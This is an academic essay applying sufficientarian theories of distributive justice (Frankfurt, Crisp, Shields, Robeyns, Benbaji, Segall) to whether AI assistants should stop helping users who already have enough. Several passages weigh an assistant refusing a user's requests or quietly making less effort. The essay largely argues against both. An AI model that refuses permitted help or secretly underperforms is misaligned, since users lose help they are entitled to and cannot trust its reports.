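The insensitivity of the headcount rule led Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, to formalize a view closer to Crisp's. They rank distributions first by a sum over the people below the threshold, where a higher sum is better:

$$\sum_{u_i<t}\left[g(u_i)-\delta_L\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is a person's lifetime well-being, and $g$ is a function that makes gains count for more the worse off the person is. The constant $\delta_L$ is at least as large as any value $g$ takes below the threshold, so each person below the threshold lowers the sum. A similar sum for everyone else is used only to break ties.

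They derive this class of rankings from ten axioms. Under absolute priority, the characteristically sufficientarian axiom, a distribution that is better for the people below the threshold is better overall, however everyone else fares. Under strong Pareto, which the headcount rule violates, a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. A transfer principle favors moving well-being from one person below the threshold to another who is worse off.

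The constant determines how much crossing the threshold matters. Suppose, to simplify, that $g$ is linear. The ranking then amounts to minimizing $S+bN$, where $N$ is the number of people below the threshold and $b$ is a fixed penalty for each of them. With $b=0$ this is the shortfall rule, and as $b$ grows it approaches the headcount rule. In Frankfurt's example, equal shares score $10+10b$ and saving eight people scores $10+2b$, so any positive penalty favours saving the eight.

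Bossert and colleagues consider a further axiom that rules out the penalty. Under this axiom, a transfer to a worse-off person is acceptable even when the giver drops below the threshold, provided the giver stays at least as well off as the recipient. That is plausible for well-being, which their numbers measure. If the numbers were units of medicine, it would be acceptable to take one unit from each of the eight survivors and give those units to the other two people, even though all ten would then have four units and die.

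Their theory also covers populations that can grow. A critical level is the level at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, leaves things exactly as good as before. *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) treats the special case in which the critical level equals the threshold. The more general paper proves that the critical level can't be lower than the threshold. If it were, adding someone at a level between the two would be an improvement for the group below the threshold. Absolute priority would then rank this above adding the same person above the threshold. But strong Pareto requires the opposite ranking, because the person would be better off above the threshold and nobody else would be worse off.

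The theorem suggests a danger for a system that scores only its own users, although signing up a user is not the same as creating a person. Ada would lower the system's score by joining, so the system could score higher by turning her away. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the list of people who count without regard to whom the system serves.

### Small gains at the line

Critics usually object to the headcount rule because it can favour the better off of two people who both lack enough. Suppose the threshold is 100, and a system can raise either one person from 99 to 100 or another from 1 to 99. Under the headcount rule it should help the first person, who would then have enough, whereas under the shortfall rule it should help the second, because that reduces the total shortfall by 98 points instead of 1. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that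 sufficientarians can avoid the main objections to their view by claiming that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that the nature of the reasons to benefit them further shifts once they have enough. Sufficientarians can make both claims without accepting the headcount rule.

Alcantud and colleagues suggest that the headcount rule captures an intuition similar to triage, that it can be reasonable to give one person a decent life instead of giving everyone a life hardly worth living. The analogy holds when falling just short is nearly as bad as having nothing, as it is with four units of Frankfurt's medicine. But in that case, 99 is the wrong score for the person who falls just short. If the scores do measure how well people's lives are going, moving from 1 to 99 is an enormous improvement and the analogy fails.

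They also describe a version with two thresholds, which counts people above the lower one first and uses the upper one to break ties. If the lower threshold were 50, the person at 1 would get priority, because the other person has already passed it. The same problem would then recur at 50. A single low threshold also makes triage more plausible, but the rule then gives no weight to changes above a very modest level.

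Crisp's compassion principle would also help the person at 1, who is worse off and has more to gain. A harder case for it is Crisp's own, where the threshold is 25 and one gain from 22 to 24 outweighs any number of gains from 26 to 100. The headcount rule is less extreme here. Neither option brings anyone up to 25, so the two tie, and a utilitarian tie-breaker would help the larger group. Under weighted priority, the answer depends on how many others would gain. The person at 22 gains 2 points, weighted by $w$, and each of the $n$ others gains 74, so the system helps the one person only if $2w>74n$, or $w>37n$. With a weight of 1,000, the system would help that person over 27 others but not over 28.

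### Four ways to give too much priority

In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight argues that lexical priority is excessive even if a morally important threshold exists. He sets the threshold at 100 and compares pairs of outcomes in which someone ends up either one point short or with enough. Under lexical priority, the option on the right is always better. The last column shows how large the weight $w$ must be for the simple formula for $W$ above to give the same answer.

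| What the case tests | Someone falls short | Everyone has enough | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 200 and 99 | 100 and 100 | Over 100 |
| Number of people | Ten at 200, one at 99 | Eleven at 100 | Over 1,000 |
| Desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 | Any |
| Fairness above the line | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 | Any |

The saints work tirelessly at useful jobs, while the equally talented sinners choose to lounge around or even burn down their own houses. Knight supposes that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90, so the outcome on the right gives the saints half what they deserve and the sinners more than twice what they deserve. In the fairness case, the third person gains one point, the second loses 100, and the first, who already had plenty, gains 100.

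Crisp could answer that a gain from 99 to 100 is trivial, and that his principle gives no priority to trivial benefits. Knight replies that benefits must then stop being trivial at some size. A tiny increase past that size would raise a benefit's weight from almost nothing to more than that of any gain above the threshold, which is hardly better than the original problem.

Some sufficientarians allow equality or priority to matter once everyone has enough. That helps with complaints about inequality among the well off, but not with these four cases, because lexical priority settles each of them before the system applies any secondary principle.

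The table also shows that a moderate weight can account for the size of the benefit and the number of people, but no weight can account for desert or fairness, because the totals above the threshold are the same in both outcomes. Knight therefore suggests balancing having enough against the total amount of benefit, the condition of the worse off, and individual responsibility. Responsibility would be awkward for a means-based system, which would have to judge how its users had lived. The designer could leave it out and still accept Knight's objections about size, numbers and fairness.

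One could reply to Knight's objection about numbers that small benefits should never outweigh serious suffering, however many people enjoy them. He answers with the example of an airport that plans to replace a shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks it would be right to build. Many people would agree, but few would feel as comfortable if they knew in advance which workers would be hurt. Knight considers that reluctance a bias towards identifiable victims, though a defender of lexical priority could say that the victims' anonymity distorts the judgment instead.

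### Rare diseases and accidents

Widerquist's *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010) shows what happens when a society makes such choices repeatedly. He assumes that a society can give every healthy person a sufficient income, that it can't prevent every illness, accident or crime that drops someone below the threshold, even if it spends everything it has, and that spending more would always bring more people up to the threshold. He offers no data for these assumptions, but they are hard to dispute.

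If helping people below the threshold has absolute priority over small benefits to the well off, society must keep giving up those benefits. For example, it must lower the speed limit by one mile per hour, because that prevents a few deaths or serious injuries and only slightly inconveniences many drivers. The same reasoning applies to each further reduction until the roads are completely safe, cars have disappeared, or the economic damage pushes more people below the threshold than the safer roads save. It also counts against Crisp's chocolates, because the lorries that deliver them sometimes hit people. Nobody ends up with anything above the threshold, so a rule that looked like a guaranteed minimum becomes a maximum.

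Widerquist directs this objection at the negative thesis, but he defines that thesis broadly enough to include lexical priority over trivial benefits, which causes the problem. He considers limiting the rule to income, which society can secure for everyone, but rejects this as arbitrary because low welfare matters just as much when it comes from illness as from poverty. Adding a second, higher threshold doesn't help either, because it would become the maximum.

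A designer has more freedom than Widerquist allows sufficientarians. A public fund that scores people only on income isn't meant to measure everything that matters, so it can leave road safety to other institutions. But security is one of the three goods in the running example, and if that includes safety from accidents and disease, his argument fully applies to the fund. Even then, the fund would use up only its own budget. Celia would get nothing from it, but she could keep what she earned elsewhere.

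Widerquist proposes giving at least a little weight to small benefits above the threshold, even though enough chocolates would then sometimes outweigh relief from pain. Knight's weighted sufficientarianism does the same, but he points out that a badly chosen weight changes nothing. Suppose the threshold is 100, and each point below it is worth 101 while each point above it is worth 1. An outcome where two people have 200 and 99 scores 20,199, so an outcome where both have 100 still ranks higher, with 20,200. The designer must justify both the threshold and the weight, and decide how much extra priority to give the very worst off.

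*Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), by the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, describes a priority for help that shrinks as people approach the threshold and reaches zero there. Someone just below the threshold, at 99, would have very little extra claim. This avoids both the most extreme trade-offs at the threshold and an abrupt loss of priority there. Lifting Bruno over his income threshold would also not be especially urgent.

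### Does the system ever stop?

Ada and Bruno lack 67 points between them. If the system has ten points to give each round and nothing else goes wrong, both have enough in the seventh round, with three points to spare. But people lose jobs and fall ill. If such setbacks add six points of shortfall per round, the total falls by only four, and clearing it takes 17 rounds. After that, the system still needs six of its ten points each round to keep people at the threshold. If setbacks add ten points or more, it never catches up. Widerquist's argument gives a reason to expect this for security, since the last cases take far more resources than the first.

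A headcount system could stop much sooner. Once it has given eight people five units each, the forty-first unit can't bring anyone else up to the threshold, so the system has nothing left to do while two people die. The designer therefore needs to distinguish whether a system has stopped because everyone has enough or because it can't bring anyone else up to the threshold.

Weighted priority makes the problem of stopping harder. It is the best answer to Knight and Widerquist, but it works by giving some value to gains above the threshold. If ten more points for Celia are worth something when the system compares them with Ada's needs, they are still worth something once Ada has enough. The shift thesis allows this because it requires only that reasons to benefit people change at the threshold, but a stopping rule requires the system to treat those reasons as if they had ended. Under lexical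 priority, the system would give Celia nothing from the start and would probably never finish helping people like Ada. With moderate weights, it would sometimes help Celia first, and the weights would give it no reason to stop once everyone had enough.

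## What the rule requires once a person has enough

If another point of income is still worth something to Celia, anyone defending a stopping rule has to explain why a system shouldn't raise her from 90 to 91. Philosophers who accept a threshold disagree about what happens above it, and assistants built on their positions would behave quite differently.

### Three views of what changes

The negative thesis is that distribution stops mattering once people have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, defend it as a claim about justice. They argue that justice is concerned with people who lack enough because they are under duress, and that inequalities between people who have enough are irrelevant to justice. On this view, Celia may have far more than Bruno without injustice to him, provided he has enough.

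Shields replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis. His 2016 book *Just Enough*, as Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, reports, makes the thesis more precise. The reason to give someone one more point has a certain weight, which changes as the person becomes better off, and Shields holds that the speed of this change jumps at the threshold. Suppose that for income the weight is

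$$m(x)=\begin{cases}200-3x & \text{if } x<50\\ 75-x/2 & \text{if } x\ge 50\end{cases}$$

Ada's next point of income then has a weight of 140, Bruno's 56 and Celia's 30. The weight falls by 3 for each point of income below the threshold and by 0.5 for each point above it. It doesn't drop suddenly at the threshold, because both formulas give 50 there. Shields doesn't say which principle should govern distribution above the threshold. According to Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, it could be equality, priority or utility, so Shields's theory is deliberately incomplete.

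Robeyns (2023), in *Having Too Much*, defines limitarianism as the view that it is morally impermissible to have more resources than one needs to flourish fully in life. She calls money above that level surplus money. She defends only a conditional version of the view and takes no position on whether wealth is bad in itself. She argues that surplus money is objectionable because it undermines political equality and because it could meet other people's urgent needs. If neither problem existed, this version would probably give no reason to object to riches. In *Why Limitarianism?*, she likewise proposes the view only for the present world and others close to it.

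### Large inequalities among people who have enough

Casal's main objection to the negative thesis is that Frankfurt's argument doesn't establish it. Frankfurt may have shown that the harms of poverty come from having too little rather than from having less than others. But as *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* recounts, Casal replied that once everyone has enough, it could still matter how unequally people share what is left.

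Suppose Ada and Bruno have just reached all their thresholds, Celia is where she was, and a shared system has 30 points to spare. If the negative thesis is true, giving all 30 to Celia is no less just than giving them to Ada. Vandamme reports a similar complaint from Shields about taxes. A government could take more from the worse off of two groups than from the better off, and there would be no objection under the thesis as long as both stayed above the threshold. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) now calls the objections decisive when the thesis is applied within a single generation, although she finds sufficiency more useful for thinking about future generations.

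A system with a stopping rule would give the 30 points to nobody, so the gap between Celia and the others would stay the same and the points would go unused. Casal's objection therefore applies to the system in a different form, since both Ada and Celia could ask what it gains by withholding the points.

Raising the threshold would make the remaining inequalities easier to accept, because few people worry about the difference between two billionaires. But as Nielsen explains, if having enough means being content, a slightly discontented person lacks enough in the same sense as a starving one, and the theory gives too little weight to the urgency of hunger. If it means having one's basic needs met, the theory gives no weight to the gap between the super-rich and people who can barely feed themselves.

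Huseby avoids this dilemma by using two thresholds. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) describes the more recent version, in which questions of justice end only at the upper level, $N$, which may be much higher than the sufficiency threshold. An assistant built this way would stop at $N$ and use the sufficiency threshold only to set priorities. The higher $N$ is, the fewer users reach it, and for users below $N$ the assistant would behave like a maximizer.

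### Nielsen's case against the shift

The shift thesis is a more direct answer to Casal, because under it people can object to inequalities above the threshold. Nielsen thinks it gives up too much in return. He asks how the reason to bring people up to the threshold should compare with other reasons, such as fairness.

If the sufficiency reason has only some extra weight, other reasons can outweigh it. Nielsen imagines a threshold of 2, with one person at 1.5 and another at 3. If the person at 3 has behaved far more responsibly, fairness could favour helping them even though they already have enough. Securing enough for everyone would then be one moral consideration among several.

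Nielsen argues that if the sufficiency reason has absolute priority instead, Shields's view is no longer distinct from a pluralist egalitarianism like Temkin's, because fairness becomes the deciding reason as soon as everyone has enough. Shields would also have to change his judgment about one of his own examples, which has six people and a threshold of 5. Nielsen adds a version in which nobody is below the threshold.

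| Distribution | First five people | Sixth person, Shields's version | Sixth person, Nielsen's version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1,000 each | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 each | 5 | 5 |
| C | One at 280, four at 5 | 4 | 5 |

In Shields's version, everyone has enough only in B, so absolute priority favours B. Shields prefers A, then C, then B, as a weighted prioritarian would.

Nielsen's argument is less damaging than it looks. Knight's and Widerquist's cases already gave good reasons to reject absolute priority, so it is not a serious problem if securing enough is one very weighty consideration among several. The comparison with Temkin is also strained, since an egalitarian can care about fairness without believing in any threshold. But Nielsen is right that some other principle has to apply after the shift. A designer who adopts the shift can't leave that principle open, as a philosopher can, because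 the assistant needs it to determine what to do for Celia.

### Defending indifference

Nielsen himself keeps the negative thesis and accepts its consequences. In his version of the example, moving from B to A makes five people better off and nobody worse off, yet a theory on which no distributive principle applies above the threshold can't rank A higher. The case closely matches a stopping rule, under which a system would leave all six people at 5 even if it could move to A.

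Nielsen replies that the numbers are misleading. If 5 stands for a stable income, decent housing, good health, access to health care, an autonomous life and good prospects for one's children, then 1,000 should mean having all of this 200 times over, which he calls meaningless. One person can have 200 times as much money as another, but critics of sufficiency rarely use money as their metric, and a very rich person may be worse off in other ways. He concludes that a gain from 996 to 1,000 isn't comparable to a gain from 1 to 5. Similarly, the value of four loaves of bread depends on whether the person who gets them is short of food.

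This is a good warning against reading too much into invented scores, but it doesn't show that people above the threshold never differ in ways that matter. A person with a secure job and chronic mild pain may have enough, and would still be better off without the pain. A utilitarian can also explain the bread example by the familiar idea that food is worth less to someone who has plenty. A means-based system does score people on income, where 200 times as much is meaningful, but that score doesn't measure how much good the extra income does.

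Vandamme separates indifference, the belief that inequalities above the threshold aren't unjust, from agnosticism, which means not knowing or declining to judge whether they are. He classes Frankfurt as indifferent and Shields as agnostic. Indifference might come from Crisp's suspicion that envy lies behind some complaints about inequality, though Vandamme points out that a judgment with an unattractive motive can still be correct. It might also come from unconscious bias, since people who have more than enough benefit from a theory that doesn't require them to share the rest.

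Agnosticism needs less defence. Vandamme gives three practical reasons for concentrating on people who lack enough: deprivation is urgent, citizens might agree on the goal of enough for everyone, and a principle of simply relieving deprivation gives clear guidance. These reasons suit a developer who would rather leave taxation and inequality to governments. They justify giving the assistant a limited job, but they would not justify it in ignoring inequalities that it causes.

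### Waiting, easing off and declining

None of these authors wrote about AI assistants, but each position suggests a way for Celia's assistant to behave now that she has enough.

The assistant could stop taking the initiative but still carry out Celia's requests. It would no longer search for better-paid jobs or higher returns on her savings, but if she asked for help negotiating a raise, it would do its best. This fits the negative thesis, since the assistant has no remaining duty to raise her share and nothing prevents her from seeking more. It also fits Celia's own attitude. Like Frankfurt's contented person, she would welcome a larger income but doesn't go looking for one.

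The designer would still have to decide what counts as a request. If Celia once told the assistant always to look for better jobs, that standing instruction would keep it searching after she has enough. Passing on an offer that an employer sends her differs from searching for offers, although Frankfurt would point out that considering the offer takes some of her attention. A sensible assistant might tell her when she reaches the threshold, ask whether she wants it to keep looking, and follow her answer until she changes it.

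Under the shift thesis, the assistant could keep helping with less effort. This makes sense in a shared system. If Ada and Celia both ask for help with job applications and there is computing time for only one thorough search, Ada gets it. A personal assistant doesn't have to choose between them. Celia's next point of income has a weight of 30 in the earlier formula, and even a weak reason to help her is enough when there is no reason against it. Doing a worse job for her would save a little computing time and help nobody. If she didn't know the assistant was making less effort, she might also mistake a cursory search for a thorough one and miss jobs she would otherwise have looked for herself.

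The assistant could also decline to increase Celia's means even when she asks. Limitarianism comes closest to supporting this, but not at an income score of 50. Robeyns sets the limit at the point where a person has all the money they need to flourish fully, which is far above most sufficiency thresholds. A limitarian wouldn't object to Celia getting richer between such a threshold and that limit.

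Refusing to help a person who is above Robeyns's line might still not serve her purposes. In a recent summary of limitarianism, Timmer explains that surplus resources should go to meeting urgent needs and reducing political inequality. If Celia's assistant declines to negotiate her raise, the money stays with her employer. A shared system could do better because it can redirect what it withholds. Hickey gives an example in which ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to two. Once nine of them have their 18 units, the tenth can justifiably hold at most 12. A system that controls all 30 units can enforce that limit, but a personal assistant usually lacks information about what the other nine have.

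Robeyns's democratic argument suggests a narrower kind of refusal. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she lists four ways that money becomes political power: funding politicians who then owe the donor something, influencing who gets to stand for office, shaping opinion through media, lobbyists and think tanks, and threatening to move a firm's production elsewhere. Rich people can spend surplus money on these with almost no loss to their own flourishing. An assistant could refuse to help a billionaire buy influence but still file the billionaire's tax return. Robeyns herself raises the objection that the real problem is the use of wealth in one sphere of life to gain an advantage in another. An assistant can target that use more easily than the wealth itself, because it sees what its user is trying to buy.

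In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Huseby concludes that limitarianism adds very little to debates about distributive justice. Whether or not that is true in general, Robeyns's two reasons for the limit are more useful to a designer here than the limit itself.

### Stopping against the user's wishes

Suppose Celia wants a higher income and her assistant won't help. She might well call the refusal paternalistic, meaning that it overrides her choices for her own good. Whether she is right depends on why the assistant refuses.

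If the assistant refuses because money would make Celia anxious or distract her from what matters, the complaint is justified. Robeyns mentions a similar argument as a possible basis for the view that riches are bad in themselves: wealth might burden rich people and their children by harming the nonmaterial parts of their lives. She cites some evidence for this but doesn't pursue the argument. It would be a strange foundation for means-based beneficence, which was supposed to supply means and leave judgments about a good life to the user. An assistant that can tell Celia she would be happier without the raise already has an account of her good, and could have promoted that directly.

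If the AI refuses to help a person gain more because of what her gain would do to other people, it isn't being paternalistic, though it may still be wrong. Robeyns's two arguments rely on this kind of reason, as would a refusal by the scheduling assistant in Yang and colleagues' example to reserve every meeting room for one manager.

A defender of the stopping rule could reply that an assistant that does nothing hasn't interfered with anyone. Celia can write to her employer herself or use another assistant. The reply is fair while she has those alternatives. It is much weaker if employers negotiate only with automated agents, or if every available assistant follows the same rule, because the refusal then determines what she can get.

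Waiting for requests mostly avoids the problem, because the assistant's default applies only when Celia says nothing, and she can change it with a sentence. The default may still not match what she wants, but neither may the opposite default, under which an assistant keeps accumulating money for a user who never asked for it.

### Forgoing benefits that cost almost nothing

Stopping also faces an ethical objection unrelated to inequality, which is that an agent that could easily do more good, and doesn't, needs some justification. Michael Slote offered one in the 1980s when he defended satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He defended it both as a moral principle and as a way to pursue one's own interests. In one of his examples, the gods offer a fairy-tale hero whatever he wants, and he asks only that he and his family be comfortably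 well off. Slote saw nothing irrational in this, even though the hero could have had more just by asking. He argued that, similarly, an act can be morally permissible because its results are good enough.

Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that if any sufficiently good outcome is acceptable, an agent may go out of its way to prevent a better one, even when the better one would require no sacrifice. Suppose Celia is due an automatic pay rise that will take her income score from 90 to 95. An assistant that accepts every outcome of 50 or more could cancel the rise, or even give away her savings until she was down to 50. No designer would want this, so a stopping rule has to limit the assistant's efforts instead of merely accepting any score that meets the threshold.

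Defenders of satisficing usually reply that an agent may forgo an improvement only when achieving it would be a burden. *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, a response to the philosopher Tim Mulgan, discusses Mary, who can throw a lighter bag or get a better result by throwing a heavier one. Once the better result takes appreciable sacrifice, it is less intuitively clear what she must do, and beyond some point people tend to think she has no duty to do more. Richard Chappell accordingly holds that agents must do the most good they can without taking on more than an acceptable burden, so they can never justify preventing an improvement that would add nothing to their burden.

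This reply justifies satisficing for people but does little to justify it for an AI. Finding Celia a savings account that pays an extra $400 a year might take a few cents' worth of computing, and the assistant doesn't get tired or give up time with a family. If only a sacrifice by the agent can excuse doing less, the assistant has almost no excuse, and Chappell's version would require it to keep going long after a human adviser could reasonably stop.

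Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, rejects both Slote's threshold of utility and Chappell's threshold of burden, and proposes instead that the ratio of utility to burden should be sufficiently high. When benefits impose almost no burden, the result depends heavily on how a designer applies the ratio. A benefit of 100 for a burden of 10 has a ratio of 10, while a benefit of 1 for a burden of 0.01 has a ratio of 100. If the designer scores the assistant's work as a whole, the assistant could achieve a very high ratio by doing one tiny favour with almost no burden. If each further favour has to pass separately, almost every favour passes, so the assistant always has something left that is worth doing.

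The better justifications for stopping therefore have to come from someone other than the AI. The philosopher Chris Tucker distinguishes two people who choose less than the best. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much good as she can, and settles for an option that gives her what she really wants. Mary (not the Mary with the bags) does care but sometimes has a countervailing reason to take less, so only Suzy is satisficing. Frankfurt's contented person resembles Suzy, so when Celia is content, her assistant can stop because *she* satisfices about money. The assistant isn't satisficing, because it is doing what she wants as well as it can.

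That reason applies to the search for a better savings account only if Celia really has no interest in one. Many contented people would take the $400 if it meant no work for them. When a gain like this comes with no conditions and doesn't affect anyone else, the case for stopping is very weak, and a standing offer to handle such gains would serve her better than saying nothing.

When its help would leave other people worse off, the assistant has a countervailing reason like Mary's. Casal's recent article describes such a reason in the case of the environment. She proposes replacing the negative thesis with the claim that once everyone has enough, people lose their most plausible justification for further damage to nature, because they no longer need it to escape deprivation. The same reasoning applies when assistants compete for scarce things. If Ada needs a cheap flat to have enough security,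 her assistant may reasonably press her claim even though another applicant will lose out. Celia doesn't need the flat to have enough, so her assistant can't use need to excuse the same loss, however little effort the application takes to send.

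## Where to set the threshold

Whether Celia needs the cheap flat depends on where her thresholds lie, which so far have only been stipulated. Sufficientarians have proposed several standards that could justify the numbers. They meant these standards for judging societies, but each would also require an AI system to find out something different about its users before it stops working for them.

### Five standards of enough

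Frankfurt's standard is reasonable contentment. To apply it, an assistant would look for signs that its user is actively interested in more money, then consider whether the user's attitude is reasonable.

Basic needs are easier to check, since ordinary records often show whether someone has food, housing and medical care. Crisp argues that this threshold is too low. He imagines a society where most people are wealthy and flourishing, and the rest are very poor but have everything they need. He thinks compassion would still give us reason to move something from the rich to the poor, even if the poor spent it on things they didn't need. His example isn't a clean test, because readers may be reacting to the gap between the two groups, which on his own account shouldn't matter.

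Crisp sets his threshold on the welfare of a whole life, and suggests that "eighty years of high-quality life" is enough for any being. He includes other animals because he thinks an impartial spectator wouldn't favour one species. In one of his cases, the threshold is 5, a thousand people in considerable pain are at level 6, and a contented dog is at 3. Pain relief would raise the people to 20, and better biscuits would raise the dog to 4. His principle appears to require giving the dog the biscuits rather than relieving the people's pain, a result he is prepared to take seriously. Most systems will never face that choice, but a threshold on overall welfare can count people as having enough while they are in considerable pain. A more practical problem is that an assistant would have to forecast how long and how good its user's life will be, which requires the account of a good life that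 means-based beneficence is meant to avoid.

Axelsen and Nielsen look at opportunities instead. They define duress as pressure that would impede any normal person's ability to succeed in a central area of life. These areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful relationships and political freedom. Someone who could study but would rather not isn't under duress. As they put it, freedom from duress frees people to succeed, beyond the survival that meeting basic needs allows.

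Axelsen and Nielsen describe two societies with equal welfare to show what is wrong with measuring contentment. In Succeedia, everyone has good enough opportunities in all the central areas. In Squandaria, many people lack health, education or respect, but they make up the lost welfare through superb facilities for counting blades of grass. If we measure only contentment, we have to rank the two societies equally, and Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is plainly more just. Their case is good when the question is what citizens can demand of each other, since citizens don't owe each other facilities for counting grass. But if a personal assistant's user loves counting grass, helping with that is part of the assistant's job. The example therefore supports their standard more for a public fund than for a personal assistant.

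They draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She holds that a life with human dignity requires a minimum level of each. *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, a later article by Axelsen and Nielsen, leaves the list open but sorts capabilities into three groups: those that serve physical needs, those people use to form and revise their own aims, and those they need to take part in a community.

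A hypothetical warehouse worker is healthy, well fed and decently housed. He left school at 12, reads with difficulty, has no realistic prospect of other work, and says he is satisfied.

| Standard | What the system would measure | Does he have enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable contentment | Whether he wants to pursue more, and whether his attitude is reasonable | Only if his satisfaction is reasonable |
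| Basic physical needs | Food, housing, health care, physical safety | Yes |
| Freedom from duress | His chances of success in each central area | No, because of his education |
| Central capabilities | What he is actually able to do and be, one capability at a time | Probably not |
| Eighty good years | The expected length and quality of his whole life | Unclear without an account of a good life |

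Choosing between these standards matters far more to him than whether a designer sets the income threshold at 50 or 52.

### One threshold or several

Nielsen described a dilemma for a single threshold. A low threshold leaves out too much, while a high one makes minor shortfalls count as urgent. If the threshold were basic needs, the warehouse worker's assistant would stop before helping him learn to read. It might never stop if the threshold were full contentment, because many users never become fully content.

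Crisp can answer some critics by raising the threshold when someone barely above it seems to deserve priority over a person living in bliss. Benbaji points out in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that raising it backfires, because Crisp gives absolute priority to everyone below the threshold. If it were 85 on a scale where 100 is bliss, the smallest nontrivial benefit to someone at 84 would outrank large benefits to any number of people at 86.

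With two thresholds, like Huseby's, hunger and mild discontent no longer count as the same kind of shortfall. Benbaji has at least three:

- The personhood threshold marks the minimum of the mental capacities that make someone a person. Benbaji imagines one patient who will fall just below it without treatment, losing about a point of welfare, and another, badly off but in no such danger, who would gain five points from the same resources. He expects most people to help the first patient.
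- The pain threshold separates moments that are bad for a person from moments that aren't. A pill that spares someone a pain, raising the moment from −1 to 0, should go to them even if it would give somebody else a pleasure worth 10. Benbaji links this to poverty: people are poor if a lack of resources makes it predictable that pain and frustration will fill their lives.
- Above the luxury threshold, any small benefit is a luxury, such as another holiday.

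On his view, a benefit matters more when more thresholds lie above the person who receives it, and people between the same two thresholds have equal priority. Suppose a designer set a poverty line at 25 and a luxury line at 85 on the income scale. Ada, at 20, would be below both lines, Bruno, at 48, would be below only the luxury line, and Celia, at 90, would be above both. An assistant could work hard for users below the poverty line, suggest opportunities to those between the lines, and wait for requests from those above the luxury line.

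This seems much better than a single line at 50, but it still gives people at 26 and 84 equal claims, which is hard to accept. A designer could add more lines between those levels, but each one brings the view closer to prioritarianism. With a line at every point, the two views would be hard to tell apart.

### Why here and not higher or lower?

The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Benbaji quotes, asks of any proposed threshold, "Why here and not higher or lower?" He sees a smooth range of levels and can't find even a broad band within it that counts as enough. When the philosopher Arthur Ripstein proposed giving people the resources for meaningful agency, Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees. His objection is about how to choose the level, so it would remain even if nobody minded that small changes near the threshold have large effects.

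Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, asks what value a threshold would serve even if everyone agreed on its level. He considers whom it might be good for, using a threshold of 20 units of welfare:

- It might be good for the giver, who shows compassion. But if a poor man strikes gold and rises above the threshold, sufficientarians call the outcome better, although nobody has been compassionate.
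- It might be good for the recipient. But suppose a spoonful of caviar would give a hungry homeless person just below the threshold exactly as much welfare as a wealthy connoisseur just above it. Sufficientarians favour the homeless person, who gains no more than the connoisseur would.
- It might be good for everyone else, or for society as a whole. But sufficientarians prefer two people at 21 and 22 to the same two at 19 and 25, although the total falls from 44 to 43 and the better-off person loses.

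Segall concludes that the value would have to be impersonal, like fairness, and that no such value fits. He rejects eliminating poverty as an answer because he thinks its value derives from something more basic.

His argument is about which outcomes are better, not about duties, and he measures outcomes in welfare. For a system that counts income, one can reply that a thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, though his caviar example rules this out by stipulation. If there is a point where extra money starts to do much less, perhaps because it no longer prevents evictions, an income threshold set there would serve welfare. *Sufficiency Grounded as Sufficiently Free*, a reply to Segall, proposes autonomy as the underlying value. That suits means-based beneficence, but autonomy also comes in degrees, so Arneson can ask his question again.

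One of Timmer's replies to Arneson is that the objection commits the continuum fallacy, the mistake of inferring that two things don't differ because no exact point separates them. Day and night are different, for example, even though no single moment turns one into the other. That is true, but Arneson can accept that some people clearly have enough and others clearly don't, because that difference doesn't determine exactly where to set the threshold. Similarly, the difference between day and night is a reason to have a street lamp with a light sensor, but somebody still has to choose the light level at which it comes on.

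Timmer also argues that a threshold can be useful without being exact. After the tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise line to see that many people lacked food, housing and health care. In doubtful cases, decision-makers could treat people as below the line. For a stopping rule, though, this only moves the line to the top of the doubtful range. If a designer is sure that 45 is too little and 55 is enough, and treats everyone in between as having too little, the assistant stops at 55. That may still be sensible, because stopping too early could leave someone poor, while stopping too late usually wastes a little effort.

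A better reply is that people can satisfy some standards completely. Timmer argues that once people are free from deprivation, being very free or extremely free from it makes no relevant difference, so a threshold there isn't arbitrary. This works for nutrition and perhaps for housing, but not for security, because no amount of savings or insurance reduces the chance of ruin to zero. A 5 percent chance of falling into poverty next year is better for a user than a 10 percent chance, and 1 percent is better still. Freedom from duress has the same problem, since it requires sufficient probabilities of success and somebody has to decide which probabilities are sufficient. Even a standard that people can fully satisfy has to be converted into an income, and an income that frees one person from deprivation may not be enough for someone who uses a wheelchair.

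In his last reply, Timmer no longer tries to discover the level. He finds two kinds of threshold in Frankfurt's definition. The amount of money with which someone is in fact content is a natural threshold, which an observer could in principle find. The amount with which it is reasonable to be content is a political threshold, because it depends on what people owe each other. Timmer says that if the best account of justice needs a threshold, fair democratic procedures can set its level, provided people can challenge it. Legislatures do something similar when they set a voting age, since they have to pick a number even though people don't suddenly gain political judgment at 18.

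This seems the right answer to Arneson for public institutions. It helps a company much less if an employee set the threshold to 50 in a settings file, since users had no say in the number and may not know it exists. It also doesn't answer Segall, because a vote can settle where the threshold goes without giving voters a reason to want one.

### Money and happiness

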